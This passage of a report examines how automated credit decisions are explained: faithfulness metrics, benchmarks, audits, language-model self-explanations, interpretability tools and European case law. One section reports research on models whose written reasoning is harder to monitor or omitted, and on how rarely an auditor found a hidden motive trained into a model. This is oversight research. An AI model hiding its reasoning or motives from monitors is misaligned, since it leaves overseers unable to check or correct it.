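- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). A low value means that the named reasons support the decision almost as strongly as the whole file does.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). A high value means that the decision loses much of its support without the named reasons.

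The loan model is simple enough that a reader can calculate all three by hand. "Removed" here means replaced by the all-clear value. The random change for infidelity clears one of the four adverse facts. Clearing them one at a time lowers the score by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

| Explanation | Top two reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
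| Shapley values | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| LIME, narrow width | History, utilisation | 0.1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| A letter with two reasons and no numbers | Utilisation, delinquency | – | 6.5 | 7 |

Narrow LIME is more faithful than the Shapley values by infidelity but less faithful by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The letter citing utilisation and delinquency is the best of the three by comprehensiveness, because removing high utilisation eliminates the whole joint penalty. It is the worst by sufficiency because high utilisation adds nothing once the short history is removed.

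The result can also depend on how a single criterion is applied. If infidelity is computed from one change that clears all four facts, the Shapley values predict the 9.5-point fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. Narrow LIME predicts a fall of about 12.5 points, so its infidelity is about 9.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals occur between every pair of the three criteria. They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three explanations of one output, and each criterion ranks a different explanation first. Switching an input on never lowers this model's score, so odd behaviour by the model does not explain the disagreement.

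### What would justify choosing one test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this result arises because the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, although another reading is that some of the tests measure faithfulness badly and better ones will replace them. On their account, an explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true, but a list of reasons leaves that claim ambiguous. "Utilisation and delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on those facts or that they were enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so an explanation can pass one test and fail the other even when both tests measure accurately.

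They break each test into three choices: which altered files to compare with the applicant's, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and find that the criteria differ only in these choices. An evaluator can then defend each choice on three kinds of grounds: explanatory grounds concern the question the explanation answers, institutional grounds the rules about what it must disclose, and normative grounds the purpose of that disclosure.

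Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to letters refusing credit, using a bank's published procedure for selecting reasons. The letter explains why the applicant was refused and not approved, which favours a comparison with someone who only just qualified and rules out some reference profiles. However, the grounds for choosing a test conflict over joint effects. Splitting the 4 points between history and utilisation avoids counting them twice, but it leaves both facts off a two-reason list, even though correcting either one would help this applicant more than correcting any other fact. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve that conflict. Their framework can expose an unsupported choice of test, but it does not always determine which test to use. An explanation that passes a well-chosen test is faithful only in the sense defined by that test.

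### Benchmarks with a known answer

Comparing explanations with a known correct answer might avoid the problem. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated artificial data from three known rules. Each person in the data had 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and scored five explanation methods, including a new gradient-based one called AGOP-IxG, against attributions calculated from the rule. The table shows results for three of the methods on two of the rules.

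| Method | Linear rule: rank correlation with the answer | Linear rule: share given to irrelevant inputs | Interaction rule: rank correlation with the answer | Interaction rule: share given to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |

Every method did worse when inputs interacted, and LIME did much worse. That fits the loan example, but the scores do not measure faithfulness directly. They compare each explanation with the rule that generated the data, and the network may have learned something else. On the interaction rule, the network classified all of its training cases correctly but only 84% of new ones, so it had memorised noise, possibly using the irrelevant inputs. An explanation that gave weight to those inputs would then describe the network accurately but receive a lower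 score.

The benchmark also defines the correct attribution as the slope of the score multiplied by the input's distance from its average. The new method has the same form, while SHAP measures something different. On two real datasets, including one on credit card default, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked inputs with their averages, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. All five methods performed almost equally well, and AGOP-IxG ranked last on one of the datasets.

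Real credit data include no known correct explanations against which to check a tool's output. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab with academics at Stanford, tested commercial tools from seven companies and several open-source ones on a representative sample of American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The study assessed whether the tools reliably identified inputs related to a decision, whether different tools identified the same ones, and whether the information helped people do a particular job, such as advising a refused applicant.

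Some tools identified relevant information for each of the regulatory tasks in the study, but none was best at all of them. This result is more encouraging for lenders than the disagreement studies, since a tool can be useful for a specific task without giving the one correct account of the model. It also means lenders can choose among several respectable tools.

### When the party that decides also explains

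Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom gives the explainer discretion when its interests oppose the recipient's. A bank that refuses a loan chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data, and they show that each choice can change the reasons given. In one test, four methods explained the same prediction by the same model, and the input that mattered most under one method mattered little under another. In the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. In a small artificial example with two population groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

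An applicant who objects to the stated reasons has little basis for a challenge, because the bank can point to a published method and ordinary settings. Bordt and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer one plausible method to another, so even an expert witness could say only that other choices would have produced other reasons. A provider can manipulate explanations deliberately, but the problem also arises without bad faith, since a bank can try three standard methods and send the least troublesome result without lying.

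A regulator could reduce this discretion by prescribing the method, the settings and the reference profile in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that examiners can exclude unreasonable methods and that some settings have principled defaults. But the choice of model would remain open, and it is hard to see how an examiner could insist on a logistic regression when a random forest performs equally well.

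The argument is weaker against a counterfactual, because a counterfactual is true or false regardless of the method used to find it. The bank's only discretion is in choosing which true counterfactual to report.

### What an examiner can check

How far an outsider can test the explanation depends on their access. An applicant with only one letter can check whether its facts are correct and whether its reasons are compatible with a refusal, but cannot test the explanation further, because many different rules fit a single decision.

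Applicants who pool their letters can look for contradictions. Suppose the refused applicant's letter cites a short history and high utilisation, but a neighbour with only those two adverse facts got a loan. The neighbour's score is −2, so the cited facts were not enough for a refusal. Failing to find such a neighbour is much weaker evidence that they were enough, since the group may not include anyone with only those two adverse facts.

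Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many cases a group needs. They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant together with a simple rule that should predict the decisions there. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a share γ of the people in the region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. The auditor sees only a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations. If every region contains at least a share λ of the population, the number of cases that suffices is, apart from constants and logarithms,

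n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the relative leeway in applying the limit γ and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final estimate. Take γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.05. If the smallest region covers an eighth of applicants, like the rule "short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency" in the loan model, the formula gives about 3,600 cases. If it covers a millionth, the formula gives about 400 million. A matching lower bound rules out any auditing method that avoids this dependence on λ in general.

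The region an explanation covers can shrink very fast as inputs are added. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three nested spheres, where the decision alternates from one sphere to the next. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either errs for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

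They conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that an explanation is trustworthy in complex, high-dimensional settings. However, their lower bound concerns the worst case for data on a sphere, and loan files are not distributed that way. They accept that anchors can be auditable in tables with few inputs. SHAP falls outside the analysis because a SHAP value is not tied to a region of inputs and implies no definite prediction about anyone else, which also makes it harder to refute. Passing the audit would only show that explanations match decisions locally, so a provider could pass it and still mislead people in another way.

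An examiner who may submit invented files can change the named facts, one at a time or together, and see whether the decision depends on them. Sixteen queries would reveal everything about the loan model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues point out that such an examiner no longer needs the bank's explanations and would do better to test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. An explanation can still suggest what to test, but an examiner who lets the bank guide that choice gives up part of the advantage of testing directly.

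If the examiner also has the source code and training data, they can confirm that the bank ran its explanation method properly, retrain the model with other settings and produce alternative explanations. These checks are enough to catch a fabricated explanation, but not to decide between two properly calculated ones that give different reasons, because full access to the model does not settle which question the explanation should have answered. The checks also take time and expertise that many examiners do not have.

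### Debugging and other cooperative uses

Bordt and colleagues limit their objection to adversarial settings and regard explanation methods as useful for debugging and scientific discovery. A developer who explains their own model has no reason to choose a method that makes it look good. Many explanations can even help, since each may expose a different fault, which the developer can investigate by querying the model.

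Even when interests are shared, the technical ambiguity remains, and the evidence on debugging is discouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists did not understand the leading interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. They also cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues described earlier, explanations did not help people notice a planted signal they had not been told to look for.

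These studies tested how people use the tools, which training might improve. The tools are more promising when a developer already suspects a specific problem, such as an X-ray model relying on a hospital tag. The developer can then remove the tag from the images, retrain the model and compare the results. This tests the suspicion without requiring the developer to trust the explanation that raised it.

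## Explanations of decisions made by language models

A language model writes text a word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. If it refuses a loan and someone asks why, it writes the reasons in the same way, based on the application, the refusal and the question. No step in this process checks what produced the refusal, so the answer reads equally well whether or not it is true. LIME and counterfactual searches at least query the model on altered applications before reporting anything, a step missing from self-explanations, in which the model states its own reasons.

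In some uses, the language model makes or drafts the decision, while in others it only writes the letter explaining a decision determined by fixed rules. The second kind of letter is easier to check because a program can run the rules.

### When fixed rules decide and the model writes the letter

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether people could reverse a refusal by acting on the explanation. The study used seven rule systems. Three encode American eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. Each is reduced to at most ten facts, so a program can work out the decision for every possible case.

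In one case, a family applies for public housing with net assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application and explained that the assets were over the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

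In this study, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. This holds exactly when the cited facts that the person may change include at least one from every reason. The loan applicant from earlier sections was refused for two reasons. One consists of short history, high utilisation and delinquency, and the other consists of short history, high utilisation and inquiries. A letter that cites high utilisation has recourse validity because that fact belongs to both reasons, but a letter that cites only the delinquency does not, because the reason that includes inquiries would still guarantee the refusal.

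The family's two reasons share no facts, so a letter that gives only one of them cannot pass. Rules written as lists of disqualifying conditions often have this structure. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of refusals with several reasons, no letter giving only one reason could pass. This figure weights every possible combination of facts equally, so it does not measure how many real applicants are in this position.

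Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models, from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The standard prompt gave the model the rules, the request and the refusal, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict in 95% of cases.

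For refusals with several reasons, between 74% and 97% of each model's explanations named a reason that really applied. The share with recourse validity varied much more, from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It fell as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 smaller open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | Four open models that reason before answering | Five Anthropic and OpenAI models |
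|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation's stated reasons are true does not reveal whether acting on them would change the decision. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete reason, changing the named facts would still have left the person refused. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, and these ratings barely distinguished the explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. Asking the judges whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed worked much better. With that question, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, ranked an explanation that gave recourse above one that did not about 97% of the time.

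Recourse validity is a generous measure because it counts any change to the cited facts, including changes not suggested in the letter. Arunkumar V also tested the advice as written. Three small models had to tell the person exactly what would need to change, and a program then made only those changes. The request succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases. When 13 models wrote to the applicant directly, their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases. This test left out the strongest models, so their 99% does not show how often their advice would work.

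In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed without changing something the study treats as outside the applicant's control, such as citizenship, so no advice could help these applicants. The study did not measure whether the models tell people this.

Models also do worse when they are not given the rules. The recourse validity of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58% without them, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agency that owns the rules can avoid this by computing the reasons and putting them in the prompt, which raised the average for three small models to 95%. A bank with a black-box model would first have to produce the reasons using one of the methods from earlier sections.

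### When the language model decides

If the language model itself makes the decision, there are no rules to run, so a tester has to go back to changing the inputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version in which a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and explains its judgement. The tester then adds the word "secretly" and asks again. If the judgement changes but the new explanation does not mention the secrecy, the explanation has left out something that mattered. If the judgement stays the same but the explanation cites the secrecy, it has named something that made no difference. A single comparison is weak evidence, so the paper combines many. The test also has the same weaknesses as other tests that change one input at a time.

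A model's stated reason for rejecting an option can be tested by changing the input so that the reason no longer applies and checking whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models quiz questions with several possible answers and a short profile of each answer. The models chose an answer, named one they had ruled out, and said what its profile lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

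The overall results were less clear. With three models and four possible answers, questions where only the missing fact made the model switch to the rejected answer were about 3.6 times as common as questions where only the irrelevant sentence did. But the difference between the two additions was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six possible answers. The strongest result was unrelated to the model's stated reason. With six answers, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to make the model switch to a profile when Rastogi added it to the one the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned.

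Suppose a model refuses an application for lack of proof of income, then approves it once the applicant supplies the proof. Rastogi's result suggests that almost any addition to the file might sometimes have had the same effect. A tester would therefore need to compare the effect of adding an irrelevant document. The tester would also need to repeat the unaltered request, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same file can get different decisions. Rastogi switched this randomness off, and every unaltered question then got the same answer again.

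Some false reasons are easier to catch. In a pilot, about 32% of the models' specific complaints were that the profile lacked a fact it did contain. An applicant who reads that the file has no proof of income can check this without access to the model. The models in these experiments were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and larger ones may make this mistake less often.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a reason given afterwards, because the model reads it while producing the answer, so it can affect the answer. But it can leave out parts of the reasoning, and this problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey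 also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A study of legal documents gives a reason for caution about relying on explanations to reveal discrimination. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used the language model LegalBERT to predict, from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which articles of the human rights convention the applicants had invoked. LegalBERT classifies documents but does not write reasons, so they explained its predictions with SHAP. They then retrained the model with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent groups of people are.

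The penalty did not reduce the differences between demographic groups, and accuracy stayed the same. But the SHAP explanations did worse on the sufficiency test in all five training runs. A version of the penalty with the word pairs shuffled had the same effect. An auditor who inferred from the changed explanations that the model now treated groups differently would have been wrong. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly. They tested only one classifier and one kind of penalty, but a single counterexample is enough to show that explanations are not a safe substitute for measuring it.

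In their set-up, highlighted words would also not reveal that the model received only the beginning and end of most documents. It could process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 80% of the documents were longer. Nothing in the middle of those documents could affect the prediction, however important it was to the case.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers can also examine the computations inside a model. Between receiving a text and producing an answer, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. If researchers could interpret these numbers, they would not have to rely on the model's own explanation.

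Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigating unwanted behaviour often depends on knowing what drove a model's decision. Translating activations into ordinary text is proving tractable, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

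In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for a more hopeful working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. If this is right, tracing a particular decision should become easier, though researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of the translation tools. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a text z describing it. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

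L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ],

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which the second copy can recover the activation must contain much of the information in it. The trained versions recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

However, this score does not measure whether the text is true as a human would read it. A language model again writes the text and invents some of it. For example, one description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the rhyme. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such errors are easy to catch by checking the original text, but that claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

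One of their investigations resembles a problem that could arise in a contested decision. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. When it replied to one in Russian, the translated activations suggested it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker from slight cues. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The translations eventually led them to faulty training data that paired English versions of prompts with replies still in the original language.

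A lender's model might infer an applicant's origin in the same way, from a file that never states it, and then write a letter that does not mention it. Translating the model's activations into text could reveal the inference. But a model can represent a fact without using it in the decision. To test whether a representation affects the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the translated text, converted it back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. In the rhyme example, replacing the rabbit with a mouse changed the model's next line accordingly about half the time.

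Other ways of reading activations can also find spurious patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis detected a response in its brain. The paper points out that several interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for untrained networks with random settings. An expert who presents an explanation based on activations as evidence should therefore be able to show that the same method does not produce a similar explanation for an untrained network.

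For now, a person contesting a decision is unlikely to obtain even a reading of the model's activations. This requires access to the model, which the provider may not grant, and the translation tool has to write hundreds of tokens for each activation. If the provider did cooperate, a tester could use a reading to choose what to test. They could remove the cue that seemed to reveal the applicant's origin, run the file again, and see whether the decision changed. A change would be much stronger evidence of the cue's influence than the reading.

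A reading that found nothing improper would be weak evidence for the lender, because an auditor using the translation tool can still miss a hidden motive. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With the tool but without the model's training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

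## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a person who wants to know why an automated decision went against them usually relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

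Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create rights by itself. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to such an explanation, only to general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their other rights. A global explanation would be enough under the first view, while the second could also require a local one.

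### When a score is the decision

Credit was a difficult case for these rules because a credit bureau calculates the score, but a bank decides whether to lend. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how, when applicants were refused, the bank pointed to the bureau's score and the bureau replied that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. When that happens, the bureau must provide the explanation.

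This puts the duty on the bureau, which knows the formula but may not know the bank's cut-off. If the bureau used Shapley values to explain the refused applicant's score in the loan model, it would list the delinquency first. It would also need to know the cut-off to tell the applicant that clearing the delinquency alone would not have secured the loan.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

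The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

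The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This settled the 2017 dispute, at least for decisions covered by Article 22. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The duty applies even if the company's system is complicated.

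The words "actually applied" effectively require a faithful explanation. A letter that presented LIME's coefficients as the bank's weights would describe a procedure the bank never applied. The bank could instead explain what the coefficients are, but few applicants would then understand the letter.

The loan model can be explained faithfully and briefly: a short credit history raises the risk only when card utilisation is also high. A model with several hundred inputs may not have an equally brief and accurate description. The judgment contains no exception for models that lack one, so the company that chose the model bears the risk that none exists. A lender could reasonably take that as a reason to choose a simpler model.

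### What "a variation in the personal data" assumes

The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This can mean a counterfactual explanation, such as "with lower card utilisation you would have got the loan", or a table showing what happens when each input changes.

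The counterfactual is the easier of the two to get right, since the company only has to run the changed file through the model. But it fits poorly with the rest of the judgment. An applicant given only a counterfactual about utilisation would not learn that the bank had also used the delinquency and the inquiries, and would learn little about the procedure.

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court decision, concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around 2,500 to 3,000 euros and been refused by all of them. The court ordered SCHUFA to state how, and with what weight, each item of data had entered her scores, using a table that gave, for each item, the score that would have resulted without it. The court thought this would help her avoid conduct that lowered her score, whereas a formula would be useless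 to her and valuable to SCHUFA's competitors.

The order requires varying one item at a time, which has the weaknesses described earlier. It also does not define a score "without" an item. The bureau could replace the item with a favourable value or average the score over other people's values. The table applies both readings to the refused applicant in the loan model, assuming that each adverse fact is true of half of all applicants.

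| Item left out | Score with the favourable value | Decision | Score averaged over applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | −0.5 | Loan | 1.5 | Refusal |
| High utilisation | −0.5 | Loan | 1.5 | Refusal |
| Delinquency | 0.5 | Refusal | 2 | Refusal |
| Inquiries | 1 | Refusal | 2.25 | Refusal |

Both versions comply with the wording of the order. From the first, the applicant learns that either of two changes would have secured the loan. The second makes it look as if no single item made the difference.

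Even the first version counts the joint penalty for history and utilisation twice, so it misleads anyone who reads the numbers as weights, which is easy to do given their order. The numbers are correct for someone who wants to know only the effect of a single change.

The Bayreuth court foresaw that several similar items might make no difference individually. In that case, SCHUFA must group them and state the score without the whole group. This helps when, for example, any one of three unpaid bills is enough to trigger a penalty, since leaving out one changes nothing. It does not help with the loan model, because history and utilisation each change the score on their own and so the grouping rule does not apply. In the variant where either fact triggers the penalty, the rule would apply only if a court regarded a short history and high utilisation as similar data, which is doubtful.

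The court also awarded the woman 3,000 euros for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted for or against her. Fines can be much larger, since the GDPR allows up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for infringing people's rights under these articles. A Dutch fine on Uber came to about 825 million euros.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

The favourable information CK received contradicted the decision to refuse her, so the Vienna court asked whether people must be able to verify an explanation. It feared that a company could otherwise send incorrect information.

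Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advises the Court of Justice without binding it, proposed a strong test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He thought the information should let the person check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result, and should describe the criteria and their weighting. A list of SHAP values would probably fail this test, because many different models can produce the same list.

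The Court of Justice did not include that test in its answer. Instead, it said that people can check their personal data under the opening words of Article 15(1), which give them access to that data. CK could also demand the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had sent to the phone company. If that profile differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure behind the actual result.

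That helps someone who has found a contradiction, though a plausible but unfaithful explanation usually contains none. If a letter gives the delinquency as the reason and the delinquency is real, the applicant has no contradiction to point to.

As a more direct check, an expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to submit at least 25 comparable cases scored by the same rule, according to Richard de la Tour. If the stated rule gave the wrong result for 10% of comparable people, a random sample of 25 would include at least one error about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). If the rule were wrong for only 2%, the chance would fall to about 40%. Both figures assume that Dun & Bradstreet does not choose the cases.

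Disclosing the files is difficult because they contain other people's data. Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute excluded access as a rule if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

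### The German rulings of October 2026

The duty to explain still depends on there being a qualifying decision, and courts disagreed about how to establish one. In June, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a lower court's ruling because nobody had established that a man's credit score had led to any particular decision about him. A mail-order company had looked up the score, and the lower court had thought it enough that such scores could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments.

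On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four claims that had been brought against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals because the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered it to explain the scores without first establishing that they had harmed the claimants. The Dresden court must now hear the cases again. But Rijo (2026) points out in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the Federal Court's reasons contain much that helps future claimants.

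Like the Austrian court, the German judges require that a company actually relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract. Since applicants rarely know what happens inside a bank, the judges made this easier to prove. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that applicants need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an adverse decision came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had required applicants to show more.

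Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. It relies on timing to establish a cause, which would be weak evidence in a scientific study, and some banks will have refused for reasons of their own. It makes more sense as a rule about who must produce evidence, because the applicant cannot see how the bank decided, while SCHUFA at least has a contract with the bank.

If the score was decisive, SCHUFA's letters from 2023 were inadequate. One of them listed types of data with ratings from "++" downwards. It also showed that SCHUFA had given one bank different estimates, between 2.13% and 22.43%, of the probability that the man would meet his obligations, but it didn't explain the difference. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at each rating, how it weighs the types of data against one another and why scores differ so widely. It does not have to reveal a mathematical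 formula or describe every step. The court did not accept the general objection that such explanations would disclose a trade secret, although in 2014 it had treated the weighting as a trade secret.

When SCHUFA must explain why the man's scores differ widely, it cannot choose the reference profile, because his other score is the reference. The explanation might then be simple, for instance that SCHUFA used different formulas for different products.

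The duty to explain weights is harder to apply to a non-linear score. The types of SCHUFA data that Rijo lists include past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, credit use and length of credit history. Each of the four facts in the loan model would fall under a different type. Delinquency and inquiries have clear weights, but a short history has no weight of its own, and the figure for its contribution depends on the question asked. A bureau that reported one such figure without the question would mislead, even if the figure were correct. It would do better to explain that history and utilisation affect the score in combination.

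SCHUFA's real formula may not have this problem. Hubrig notes that the bureau has been moving since spring 2026 to a new score based on twelve criteria. If that score just adds up points for each criterion, a table of points would explain it completely.

The judges set two further limits. SCHUFA told the court that it calculates its "base score" only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If the Dresden court confirms this, nobody can demand an explanation of the base score under Article 15(1)(h), because that score affects no contract. The GDPR also gives no right to information about a score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative the score is to a lender about the person. An applicant can therefore learn how SCHUFA calculated a score without learning whether the method predicts well.

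Hubrig objects that people can now examine the system only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it, which reduces a right of control to a means of limiting damage. The criticism is fair as applied to Article 15(1)(h), which gives little help to a person who wants to correct a misleading score before applying for a mortgage.

### Rules that apply from November 2026

Germany has since filled part of that gap with section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, in force from 20 November 2026. National rules implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply on the same day. The EU's AI Act contains another right. The table compares these provisions with the GDPR.

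| Rule | Who must explain | When | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| German Act, section 37a | Whoever calculates the score | On request | The data and criteria used, the weighting of the most influential ones, the score's *Aussagekraft*, and the scores and their recipients |
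| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | A decision with significant adverse effects based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

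The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, contains the wording of section 37a. The duty to explain does not depend on a refusal, so people can ask before a score has done any harm. The section also goes beyond the GDPR by requiring information on *Aussagekraft*. But the Federal Court of Justice found that word too vague in the Dresden court's order against SCHUFA, along with the phrase about criteria that influence the score "most strongly". Both expressions are in the new section, so German courts will have to define them. For the second, they will need to choose a measure of influence, and for the loan model that choice determines which criteria come first.

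Section 37a bars scores from using age, sex, address data or payments into and out of bank accounts. A list of criteria and weights can show that a formula leaves them out, but it will not show whether a permitted input, such as the length of someone's credit history, is largely a proxy for age.

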